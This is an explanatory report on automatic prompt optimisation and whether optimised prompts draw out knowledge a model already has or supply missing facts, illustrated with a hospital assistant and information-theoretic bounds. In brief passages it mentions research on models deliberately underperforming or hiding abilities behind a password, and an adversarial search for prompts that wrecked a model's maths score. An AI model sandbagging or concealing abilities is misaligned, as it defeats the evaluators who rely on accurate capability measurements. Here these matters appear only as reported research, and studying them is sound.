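# Prompt optimisation and missing knowledge: what a better prompt can draw out of a language model and what it has to supply

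## What it means for a model to know something, and what a prompt can change

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for instructions that make a language model score higher on a task. The search changes only the prompt and leaves the task model, which answers the questions, as it was. An optimiser model, which may be the task model itself or a stronger one, writes candidate instructions, and a program tests them on a set of examples and keeps those that score best. Such searches often raise scores, but it is less obvious why. A new prompt may bring out something the task model had already learned, or it may supply information the model never had. The difference matters most in specialist work, such as in a hospital or law firm, where a wrong answer may come from a missing fact that rephrasing the prompt will not supply.

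### Weights, tokens and context

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. A program builds an answer one token at a time by picking one of the possible tokens, adding it to the text and running the network again.

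Those probabilities depend on the weights and on the context. The weights are the network's internal numbers, often many billions of them. During pretraining, the network predicts the next word over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The weights come to store facts in the process. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence naming the author of *A Room of One's Own*; a network that learns to finish it has learned something about Virginia Woolf. Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights, without documents or tools. The context, which Anthropic likens to a working memory, is the text available to the model as it answers: the instructions, the question, any attached documents, and the part of the answer it has already produced.

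The model computes P(answer | prompt, question; θ), where θ stands for the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes θ. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt leaves θ unchanged and affects only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an answer. A prompt can therefore help by steering the network towards using what the weights hold or by supplying the needed information, and it often does both.

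### One assistant, two wrong answers

Suppose a hospital sets up a language model as an assistant for its staff. A nurse asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, may take ibuprofen for back pain. A clerk asks for the hospital's internal billing code for a ten-minute telephone assessment.

Combining ibuprofen with a blood thinner is well known to be dangerous. The European Society of Cardiology reported a Danish study of 51,794 people on blood thinners, in which painkillers of ibuprofen's class were associated with a 2.09 times higher risk of internal bleeding (1.79 times for ibuprofen). Such warnings are common in leaflets and textbooks, so the training text of any large model almost certainly included them. *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* found that both chatbots could give reliable basic advice.

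Billing codes are different because hospitals make up their own. At one Texas hospital system, a department submits a form, a weekly committee reviews it, and the department then receives its new hospital charge code, according to UTMB's *Hospital Patient Financial Services* page. Some hospitals publish their lists, but suppose this one does not, and created the code after the model's training ended. The weights then cannot contain the code, and the assistant can at best produce something that looks like one.

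Suppose the assistant gets both questions wrong. The nurse pasted in four pages of unrelated notes, and the assistant approved the ibuprofen, though it would have warned her if she had asked plainly about the two drugs. This is an elicitation failure, in which a model answers wrongly despite having the information it needs. The assistant also gave the clerk an invented code. This is a knowledge deficit, in which the information is not in the model's weights and nobody supplied it.

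Each error has its own remedy. Elicitation means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has, here perhaps by telling the assistant to list the patient's drugs and check each pair before answering. Provision means putting information the model lacks into the prompt, here the hospital's code table. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025) drew this contrast for prompt optimisation in *Beyond Elicitation*. They argued that most existing methods search for wordings that draw out ability the model already has, and so can do little where the knowledge is absent. A line in the prompt about warfarin and ibuprofen would also have corrected the answer the nurse received, even though the model's weights already held the fact. An improvement after provision therefore does not prove that the model lacked the knowledge.

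An accuracy score doesn't show why a model gets questions wrong. Suppose a test has fifty questions on drug interactions and fifty on billing codes. One version of the assistant answers every interaction question correctly but misses twenty codes because the table in its prompt is incomplete. Another has the full table but misses twenty interaction questions because its prompt tells it to answer in a single word. Both score 80%. Rewording the prompt may be enough to fix the second version, but it won't help the first, which needs the missing codes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of standard tests of factual accuracy. If a model cannot name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), the error alone does not show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it. For developers, who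 can change the weights, a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a fact the model can't recall calls for better training after the pretraining stage. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in fine-tuning, where a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start with identical scores.

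"Elicitation" is also used more loosely. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses the term for surfacing dormant abilities, by prompting or by fine-tuning, while the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes access to a command line or the internet. The broader use suits a British government evaluator who wants to know the most that anyone could do with a model, wherever the information comes from. The source does matter when the question is what the weights hold, so a web search counts here as provision.

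A model may also fail to report honestly what it believes, or underperform on purpose, but these are separate problems. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) addresses the first. *The Elicitation Game* addresses the second, using models that researchers trained to hide abilities unless given a password.

### When does a model count as knowing a fact?

This report has so far relied on the phrase "the model holds the fact", but researchers disagree about what that requires. The usual test is a fill-in-the-blank sentence, and one correct completion is enough to pass. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may answer "Berlin" when the sentence begins "The capital of Germany is" and "Hamburg" when the same statement is worded more clumsily. They take five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and restate each in terms that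 could apply to a language model. On the strictest reading of knowledge as true belief, a model knows a statement only if the statement is true and the model also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. An assistant that recites the warfarin warning and then approves ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin would fail. A more practical definition requires only that the belief support correct predictions on related and relevant matters. In their survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

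Calderon and colleagues avoid having to choose by measuring both whether a fact is encoded and whether it is known. They put each question to a model eight times, and the grade is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong. A fact is encoded if the grade exceeds one half on at least one of two very favourable tasks. In one, the model continues the original source text, cut off just before the answer. In the other, the same text ends in a direct question. A fact is known if the grade exceeds one half on each of four ordinary questions, which vary the phrasing and also reverse the relation, so that the answer in one question is the subject of another.

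Elicitation can help with facts that fall in the gap between the two measures. A recall failure is an encoded fact that the model does not produce in reply to an ordinary question. (Calderon and colleagues use the term only for facts that the model still fails to produce after reasoning at length.) The nurse's case resembles a recall failure, because the assistant would very likely continue with bleeding if given a leaflet that breaks off after "patients on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen because together they raise the risk of". The definition of encoding is behavioural, so it needs no access to the weights, but it can miss a fact that is in the weights if the model fails both tasks.

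*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses a similar idea to sort knowledge into four classes. It represents a piece of knowledge as the set of all question-and-answer pairs that could express it, though testers only ever try some of them. The model passes on a pair if it assigns the correct answer a probability above a threshold ε.

| Class in the survey | Condition | At the hospital |
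|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Above ε for every pair that testers try | Warfarin is a blood thinner |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Below ε for some pair that testers try, above ε for some possible pair | Warfarin and ibuprofen interact, a fact the assistant misses amid long notes |
| Model-specific unknown | Below ε for every possible pair, though people know the answer | The code for a telephone assessment |
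| Model-agnostic unknown | No valid pair exists, because nobody knows the answer | The code for a service the hospital has yet to introduce |

The survey lists prompt optimisation among the remedies for prompt-sensitive known knowledge. On that view, a search for better prompts by definition only draws out what the model already knows, so supplying the missing billing code is not part of the optimiser's task. Xu and colleagues reject this restriction, and their optimiser is meant to write missing facts into the prompt.

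Under the conditions in the table, one successful prompt is enough to show that a fact was already in the weights, provided the prompt does not give the answer away. The formulas do not include this restriction, so the assistant would pass the test for the billing code if the code table were pasted into the question. Calderon and colleagues guard against this by choosing source passages in which the answer does not appear before the cut. A long run of failed prompts is evidence that a fact is absent, but it cannot prove it, because nobody can try every possible expression of the fact.

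### What "domain knowledge" covers

Complaints that a model "lacks domain knowledge" lump together several kinds of knowledge. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025) defines domain knowledge broadly, as specialised information or expertise pertinent to a particular field, and its medical examples include terminology, treatment plans and drug interactions. Xu and colleagues list facts, precise terminology and patterns of reasoning. Anyone writing a prompt needs to know how many questions one added line will help with.

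An isolated fact helps a model answer questions about that fact and little else. If the hospital has 500 arbitrary billing codes, a prompt that lists 499 of them doesn't help the model work out the last one. An optimiser that learns from examples has the same limitation, because corrected answers about some codes contain no information about the others.

Hospital staff may write "tele-10" for a ten-minute telephone assessment. If the abbreviation is new to the assistant, it will have trouble with every question that uses it, however much it has learned about telephone assessments. One definition in the prompt fixes the problem for all of those questions. It provides the meaning of the hospital's term and so elicits the relevant knowledge already in the weights.

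A general rule covers cases that nobody has written down. For example, if the code for every telephone service is the code for the matching clinic visit plus the letter T, a prompt that lists the clinic codes needs only one more sentence to cover the telephone codes. An optimiser could infer that rule from enough examples, but it could not infer arbitrary codes this way. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of code can therefore give a misleading picture of what optimisation achieves. A model may also fail to apply a rule that is in its prompt. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tested models with a repository of 4.94 million rules and found that the rules' abstract wording matched the wording of questions poorly, which made both finding and applying the right rule unreliable at that scale.

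*Beyond Factual Knowledge* treats rules as a form of procedural knowledge, that is, knowledge of how to act or reason. A procedure in the narrower sense is a sequence of steps: read the medication list, pick out the blood thinners, check each painkiller against them, then answer. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) traces the distinction between factual and procedural knowledge to cognitive science, which separates declarative knowledge, which a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which a person uses in skilled performance. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) shows how to separate the two in a prompt. For its pilot study, GPT-5.2 wrote two kinds of hint for a question. The factual hint gave definitions and relationships but no steps towards a solution, and the procedural hint gave reusable steps but no concrete numbers or intermediate results. The general procedure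 for checking drug interactions probably appeared many times in a large model's training data, so a prompt that spells it out may only cue the model to use it. But the hospital's own sign-off procedure, like its billing codes, is not in the model's weights.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Some errors that look like missing domain knowledge have another cause. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy wants every answer about drug interactions to refer the nurse to the duty pharmacist, but nobody has put this in the prompt. The assistant gives sound medical advice without the referral, and a reviewer marks it wrong. The assistant had the medical knowledge it needed but lacked information about what the pharmacy wanted.

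Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call such a prompt underspecified because it omits essential requirements and so leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and compared how often models met each one when the prompt did and didn't mention it. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases the models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and only 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. The pharmacist's referral is a conditional requirement. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, the rate fell by more than 20% almost twice as often for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

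A default that happens to suit the user is still a guess. Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Questions the Right Way*, argue that rewording cannot do better. Automatic methods can rephrase, expand or reorder what a user wrote, but they cannot supply a constraint that the user never stated, and a system that fills the gap by inference is inventing requirements. Their alternative is a program that interviews the user first. In its trial sessions the questions brought out, among other things, a hard budget cap and a digestive condition that bore on a travel plan. Only four people took part, too few to measure any benefit, but the argument does not depend on the trial: no analysis of the original request could have revealed the traveller's budget. (Sankar and colleagues call this questioning "elicitation" too, though here it is the user who holds the missing information.)

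Their argument applies to one person with one new task. An organisation that runs a prompt optimiser usually has scored examples, and the scores can reflect a requirement that the prompt leaves out. If reviewers at the hospital mark down every answer that omits the duty pharmacist, an optimiser given their verdicts may detect the pattern and write the missing instruction. The information then comes from the reviewers, and the optimiser only puts it into words. More specific verdicts seem to help a good deal. Yang and colleagues found that standard optimisers helped little with unstated requirements, while optimisers that received feedback on each requirement separately improved results by 4.8% on average over the baselines.

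## How prompt optimisers work, and where the information in an optimised prompt comes from

When reviewers at the hospital mark an answer wrong, their judgement affects the prompt through a loop that almost all prompt optimisers share. Suppose the developers start with the prompt "Answer staff questions accurately" and have a few hundred past questions with correct answers.

1. The program runs the current prompt on a small batch of questions and records the assistant's answers.
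2. It compares them with the correct answers and collects the errors.
3. It puts the prompt, and some record of how the prompt performed, into a longer prompt for the optimiser model (a meta-prompt) that asks for revised versions.
4. It tests each candidate on more of the questions and computes a score.
5. It keeps the best candidate, or the best few.
6. It starts again from those until the budget runs out.

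Developers usually count the budget in rollouts, each of which is one run of the system on one question, including the grading. They also set aside test questions that are not used in the search. Optimisers differ most in step 3, which largely determines what information can get into the prompt.

### From bare scores to full transcripts

OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives the optimiser model fairly little information. Its meta-prompt contains earlier prompts with their scores, a description of the task and a few example problems. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reproduces one for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the aim is to find a good opening phrase for each answer. "The answer is" scores 51, an empty phrase 40, and "Let's solve the problem" 72. The optimiser model receives none of the task model's wrong answers, so it has to infer from this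 list what the better phrases have in common. It does receive a few labels, because the example problems include their solutions.

The method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), known as APO or ProTeGi, adds written criticism. The optimiser model receives a sample of errors and describes what is wrong with the prompt. At the hospital, it might write that the prompt never asks which other drugs the patient takes. In a further request, it edits the prompt to remove the flaw. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a survey, calls these criticisms "textual gradients", after the numerical gradients used to train a network. It reports that APO improved on the starting prompts by up to 31%. APO also uses beam search, keeping several prompts at a time. In the configuration that *Introducing MAPO* (2024) largely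 adopted from APO, each batch has 64 examples, each surviving prompt produces eight new candidates, and the best four survive each of six rounds.

What an optimiser model can add to a prompt depends a good deal on how much information it receives about each error. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) reproduces the meta-prompt of a related method, PE2, which lists each question with the model's wrong answer and the correct one. An optimiser model given such a list can copy a correct answer, such as a billing code, straight into the prompt.

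*PromptAgent* (2023) searches a tree in which each node is a prompt and each branch is a piece of error feedback that leads to a revised prompt. The Monte Carlo tree search algorithm selects which branch to extend next, balancing branches that have scored well against branches that it has hardly explored. It can return to an earlier prompt when a line of revisions stops improving the score. According to the paper, this is useful because some error feedback adds details of a single example to the prompt that do not help with the rest of the task.

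GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) gives the optimiser model far more information. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed it for systems that may chain several prompts together, such as one that writes a search query and another that answers from the results. The optimiser model receives the full transcript of a run, including the task model's reasoning and any tool output. It also receives any text the grader produced while scoring the run, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the documents that a search failed to find.

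In each round, GEPA picks an existing candidate and runs it on three training examples. The optimiser model rewrites one of the candidate's prompts using the transcripts and feedback, and GEPA runs the new version on the same three examples. If the average score improves, GEPA runs the new version on the whole validation set, which has 300 questions in some of the experiments. Otherwise, it discards the revision.

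GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next from a Pareto front. For every validation question, it records which candidates have the highest score. It drops any candidate that another one dominates, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on many questions. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in the pool if it is the best on a few unusual questions. In a comparison on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.44 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.05 for always revising the top scorer and 5.11 for beam search.

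Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks: answering questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article (HotpotQA), checking claims against Wikipedia (HoVer), following precise formatting instructions, answering queries without leaking private details, and two sets of mathematics problems. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.03% to 65.22%, with the largest gain on HotpotQA, from 38% to 69%. MIPROv2, a rival optimiser that also adds worked examples to the prompt, gained less than half as much. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.23% to 54.85%, using an average of 3,936 rollouts per task. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, brought the same model to 48.91% with 24,000 rollouts per task. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, at 38% to 32%, a difference of about two of the 30 problems.

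GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts for selection. It used only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples to reach its best prompt on a task, so the choice of those examples matters. In *AdaGEPA*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) replaced at most one of the three examples in a batch with one that targeted a known weakness of the current prompt. At equal budgets, this raised average validation scores across six benchmarks. They reasoned that a revision that fixes the selected errors may leave others unfixed or damage answers that were already correct.

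### Domain facts in GEPA's published prompts

GEPA's meta-prompt instructs the optimiser model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", on the grounds that the task model may not have access to much of it later. The optimiser is therefore told to supply domain knowledge, and the prompts that Agrawal and colleagues published do contain such knowledge, alongside a great deal of instruction.

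| Prompt | Content | Where it can help |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, final answers (GPT-4.1 Mini) | Al Ewing helped the artist Henry Flint create the comic *Zombo* | One question |
| HoVer, search queries (Qwen3 8B) | "Ali Qushji died in 1474, not the 1960s" | Claims about one man |
| HotpotQA, summaries (Qwen3 8B) | "major commercial airports typically have towers" | Any question about control towers at such airports |
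| HotpotQA, final answers (GPT-4.1 Mini) | Give a nickname alone, without a sentence around it | Every question that asks for a nickname |
| Code for a new AMD chip (GPT-4o) | Avoid non-existent functions such as `aie::exp` | Every program for that chip |

Ewing's name appears in the prompt as the correct answer to an example question, so the optimiser model almost certainly copied it from the labelled data. The 300 test questions are different, so his name cannot account for much of the rise from 38% to 69%. The nickname rule is more likely to have contributed, because it describes what the grader accepts, an unstated requirement like the hospital pharmacy's. Qushji's date is harder to trace, because it could have come from either a training example or Qwen3 8B's own weights. The prompt for final answers also includes an instruction for GPT-4.1 Mini to fall back on "trusted knowledge from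 your training" if the retrieved summaries fall short, which elicits knowledge without supplying any.

The advice about the AMD chip could also have come from technical manuals, since the feedback for programs of this kind could include manual passages retrieved to match each compiler error. The programs GPT-4o wrote on its own, with up to ten attempts at each, used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. This rose to 16.33% when GPT-4o had manual passages in its context as it wrote, and to 26.85% with a single GEPA prompt and no look-up during writing. GEPA optimised the prompt on the same programs used to test it, so the last figure does not show how well the prompt would work on new ones. But it does show that an optimised prompt can hold useful information about a system that the task model handled badly.

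Extra facts can also lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for prompts that kept the task intact but reduced the score. One such prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an otherwise ordinary instruction. With it, GPT-5 Mini's score on the AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most answers with the literal answer placeholder instead of a number.

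### When only a total score comes back

Many organisations cannot give an optimiser corrected examples. A company that changes the system prompt of a live product may learn only that satisfaction went up by a point that month. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) presents ReElicit, an optimiser for this situation that receives one number for each prompt and no individual errors, correct answers or transcripts.

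ReElicit first has the optimiser model compare the earlier prompts and their scores and name a few properties on which the prompts differ, such as how tightly they control the format of an answer. The optimiser model then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each property, without seeing the scores. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the ratings to predict the score of any combination of properties and how uncertain that prediction is. An algorithm picks combinations with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, and the optimiser model writes new prompts to match them. In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote prompts for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 prompt evaluations per task. Over ten tasks, ReElicit had the best overall results among methods given only total scores, including a version of OPRO.

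Lin and colleagues designed ReElicit for sample efficiency, but it is also a useful contrast with GEPA because its optimiser model has no labels to copy. If a ReElicit prompt contains a fact about the domain, it most likely came from Llama 3.3 70B's weights or from the task description. The smaller model may lack that fact, in which case the prompt provides knowledge without any labelled examples.

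### Counting the information

If the hospital's final prompt contains a correct billing code, the code must have come from the optimiser model's weights, the labelled examples (along with the task description and starting prompt that people wrote), the feedback, or outside tools such as a search of the hospital's documents. The feedback includes the task model's transcripts, so it can also carry facts from the task model's weights into the prompt. Random variation in what the optimiser model writes may produce a correct code by luck, but it adds no information about which code is correct.

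Information theory states this exactly. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Let F be the facts that the test asks about and P the final prompt. Let O stand for the optimiser model's weights, E for the examples and other text that people supplied, B for the feedback and T for the output of tools. The search computes P from O, E, B and T, with random choices that have nothing to do with F. The data-processing inequality then gives

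I(F; P) ≤ I(F; O, E, B, T).

Processing the inputs cannot increase the information they contain about the facts. An optimiser can summarise, combine and clarify its inputs, which may help the task model a great deal, but the prompt cannot contain more information about the hospital's codes than the inputs did.

The inequality also limits what selection by score can achieve. Suppose an optimiser model has no information about the codes and never receives a correct answer. It writes eight candidate prompts a round for 60 rounds, and the program keeps the one with the best score each time. A choice among eight options conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 60 rounds convey at most 180 bits. If the hospital has 200 arbitrary codes, each equally likely to be any of four options, the full list needs 200 × 2 = 400 bits, so the search cannot reliably produce it.

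At two bits per code, 180 bits would be enough to specify 90 of the 200 codes exactly. A scheme that tolerates some errors could get more codes right, up to a theoretical limit of about 78%. Real searches will fall well short of this limit. A table of guesses gets 50 codes right on average, and the best of eight such tables gets about 59.

Selection conveys even less information under APO's own settings. Keeping four of 32 candidates conveys about 15 bits, so six rounds convey fewer than 100. Corrected answers convey much more, since a single batch of 64 four-way codes shown with the correct answers contains 128 bits. In ReElicit, a score on 250 questions can take 251 values, so 30 scores could convey at most 239 bits. They actually convey far less because sensible prompts get similar scores. To extract codes from the scores, the optimiser would have to write prompts that test one guess after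 another.

### Arbitrary facts and rules

Now suppose the hospital uses 200 arbitrary codes as training examples and tests the assistant on 100 others, for which the first 200 are no help. With no tools, and with no feedback on the held-out codes, everything the assistant could draw on for the test comes down to the two sets of weights:

I(F; P, θ) ≤ I(F; O, θ),

where θ again stands for the task model's weights. If accuracy on the held-out codes rises well above chance, then either the task model already had the codes and the new prompt elicited them, or the optimiser model had them and wrote them into the prompt. When one model plays both roles, only its own weights are left as a source.

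How to interpret a result therefore depends on which model wrote the prompts. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini, so their gains could include facts that only the stronger model knew. In one test by Agrawal and colleagues, prompts that the smaller Qwen3 8B had produced for itself raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. That gain is unlikely to have come from facts the smaller model knew, and better instructions and information from the examples are more plausible sources.

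A prompt can also raise the score on held-out facts by making the assistant answer more often. If the assistant used to reply "I don't know" to every question about codes, a prompt that makes it pick one of four options will lift its score from zero to about 25% by guessing alone. The new score should therefore be compared with the score from guessing. The validation questions used to select prompts also need to cover different facts from the test questions, because each validation score gives the optimiser a little information about the facts being tested.

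The optimiser model can, however, infer a rule, such as the letter T for telephone codes, from one or two corrected examples. Even if it had to consider all 26 letters, placed either before or after the clinic code, there would be only 52 possible rules, or less than six bits of uncertainty. Once the rule is in the prompt, it also covers codes that appeared in no example.

Neither model's weights contained that rule. The claim that optimisation "only elicits" is therefore wrong when the examples reveal a rule the task model did not know. The ability to spot patterns was already in the weights, but the letter T came from the hospital's examples. The survey of knowledge boundaries treats prompt optimisation purely as elicitation, so it does not account for this case.

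Most real domains lie between the two kinds of code. Drugs fall into classes, for example, so a corrected answer about ibuprofen and warfarin also gives some information about naproxen. Facts that look arbitrary may also follow statistical patterns that nobody meant to put in the data. Researchers first ran into this problem several years before optimisers wrote prompts in plain English.

### AutoPrompt and the network that knew nothing

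The LAMA benchmark, released in 2019, tests how many facts a language model learned in pretraining. It uses sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", for 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. The model tested was usually BERT, an early language model trained to fill in blanks. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued that any one wording gives only a lower bound on how many facts a model has learned, since another wording might have drawn out the answer. They mined text for better wordings, paraphrased them and combined the results of several, which raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. They took the higher figure as a tighter lower bound.

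*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) replaced all the human wording. It adds a few "trigger" tokens to each sentence, using the same ones for every fact in a relation. At each step it uses the network's gradients to estimate which replacements for one of the tokens would most increase the probability of the correct answers on training examples, then tests the top few and keeps the best. The result is a hard prompt, meaning one made of ordinary tokens, but it seldom reads like language. For judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa, the best prompt was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which scored 91.4%, compared with 85.2% for a hand-written one. On LAMA, AutoPrompt scored 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt.

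None of the training facts appeared in the test, so Shin and colleagues could attribute the higher score to knowledge BERT already had. In the terms used above, that interpretation is sound if the facts are arbitrary, so that learning Dante was born in Florence doesn't help predict where John Donne was born. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, checked that condition by training simple classifiers on the training facts, without a language model. The classifiers still got many of the test facts right. One that always gave the most common answer for a relation scored 17.3%, and another that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%.

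The patterns were easy to find. French was the answer to 60% of the questions about native language, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. Anything with "football" in its name was probably a member of FIFA. The word-based classifier scored 62% on manufacturers, where the answer is often part of the product's name (as in "Chevrolet Impala"). An optimised prompt has room for such patterns. BERT's vocabulary has about 29,000 tokens, so naming the most common answer takes fewer than 15 bits, while five trigger tokens can hold about 74.

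Zhong and colleagues tested whether optimisers exploited the patterns by running them on a copy of BERT with random weights. This network had not been trained on any text, so any fact it produced, beyond lucky guesses, had to come from the training examples by way of the prompt. They tested AutoPrompt and their own method, OptiPrompt, which tunes a soft prompt, which is a short series of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Good search methods found prompts that drew a non-trivial number of correct "facts" from the random network. A wholly random network is hard to steer, so this test may understate the problem. They therefore also tried randomising only the vectors with which BERT represents its input words, and both methods extracted correct answers there too.

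OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on ordinary BERT, against 31.1% for the hand-written prompts. The controls showed that part of this gain came from learning the training data and part from recalling what BERT already knew. Zhong and colleagues then split the test facts into those the random controls could predict and those they could not. OptiPrompt beat earlier methods on both groups, so it seems to have been better both at absorbing the training data and at eliciting what BERT knew.

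For two of the relations Zhong and colleagues tested, a country's capital and the reverse, nearly every fact has a different answer, so the training facts offer almost no help and the simple classifiers scored 0.3% or less. Hand-written prompts did best on these relations, at 68.0%, compared with 58.0% for AutoPrompt and 60.7% for the best version of OptiPrompt. The researchers suspect that good prompts for these relations are rare and hard to find. Two relations are weak evidence, but they fit the view that much of the optimised prompts' advantage on other relations came from patterns in the training facts.

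Two years later, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still described it as unclear whether optimised prompts gave the models new knowledge. It offered two possible explanations for the gains. The prompts might draw out knowledge the models already had by resembling the pretraining text more closely, or they might overfit the distribution of facts in the test.

The random network turned out to be an imperfect control for what a prompt learns by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tuned a soft prompt of 200 vectors so that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would label words as nouns, verbs and so on. GPT-2 scored 94.28% with trained weights but only 13.14% with random weights, which suggested that the prompt had learned almost nothing by itself, since always giving the most common label would score 12.58%. They then assigned each distinct word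 a label at random and tuned a new prompt on those labels. The trained model got 74.48% of them right, against 7.66% for the random network, even though GPT-2's weights could not have contained the random labels.

The prompt had evidently stored many arbitrary word-and-label pairs from the training data, but only a trained network could use them. A test on a random network can therefore badly underestimate how much information a prompt has stored from its training data. A random network also cannot be used to check GEPA, because it cannot follow instructions in English. Arbitrary labels can still be used for the test with any model that can read the prompt, because no model's weights can contain a label that the experimenter has just made up.

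## What theory says a prompt can do to a fixed model

Results on what a prompt can do while a model's weights stay fixed can look contradictory, largely because they depend on different assumptions about the weights. One theorem shows that prompts can make a single transformer (the network design behind almost all current language models) compute anything a computer can. Yet in one experiment, tuning a prefix failed completely to make a small transformer sort numbers in reverse order.

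### A prompt as evidence about the task

A model trained on many kinds of text has to infer from the opening words which kind it is continuing. After a list of ingredients, for example, cooking instructions are likely. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains prompting as a use of this ability.

They define a task, τ, as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In their idealised version of pretraining, a program repeatedly draws a task from a prior distribution P(τ), generates sequences from that task and adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error. If the network is flexible enough and training runs to completion, it ends up predicting like a Bayesian mixture of all the tasks:

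P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, τ) × P(τ | text so far).

The sum is over tasks, and becomes an integral if the tasks form a continuous range. The second factor is the posterior, the probability of the task given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(text so far | τ) × P(τ).

A prompt adds text at the start, which changes the model's posterior but not its prior, because training has built the prior into the weights. Telling the hospital's assistant to check every pair of drugs makes it more likely to continue with careful pharmacological writing, which it learned to produce in training. In this account, elicitation means raising the posterior probability of a task that already had some probability in the prior.

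Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if the prompted model predicts about as well as the best possible predictor for the target. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, some long enough prompt is optimal if the target is a single task with a prior probability above zero. This is because some sequence of tokens concentrates the posterior on the task, and the predictor's mixture over tasks then predicts about as well as the best predictor for that task.

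The first limit applies when the target is a mixture of several tasks. Evidence in the prompt tends to narrow the posterior to one task, so there may be no prompt that keeps it spread over the right ones. The second applies to tasks substantially different from everything in pretraining. Their prior is zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so their posterior stays at zero whatever the prompt contains.

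Real models only approximate this ideal, because their size and training data are limited. Genewein and colleagues expect the approximation to improve as models do, but concede that it is hard to say what is substantially new to a frontier model, since nobody knows its pretraining distribution exactly.

### One coin and two coins

Coin flips make both the condition and the first limit easy to calculate. Suppose every training sequence comes from a different coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a prefix of L flips with a heads, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a probability of heads of

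(a + 1) / (L + 2).

If the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prefix of 18 flips with 3 heads sets the predicted chance of heads to 4/20 = 0.2. But the predictor is still uncertain about the coin, so later flips can pull its prediction away from 0.2. If 4 of the next 10 flips are heads, the prediction rises to 8/30, or about 0.27. A prefix of 998 flips with 199 heads also gives a prediction of 0.2, but the same ten flips raise it only to 0.202. A hard prompt may therefore have to be long to fix the task firmly, even when the task is well within the training distribution.

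Now suppose half the target sequences come from a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads and half from one with a 0.8 chance. After any prefix, the posterior density for a chance of heads θ is proportional to θᵃ(1 − θ)ᴸ⁻ᵃ. This curve has at most one peak, but the target has two. After five heads and five tails, the ideal predictor for the mixture gives the two coins equal probability. One more head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely as the other, and the prediction jumps from 0.5 to 0.68. The predictor trained on all coins moves only from 0.5 to 7/13, or about 0.54, and a longer balanced prefix would make it move even less.

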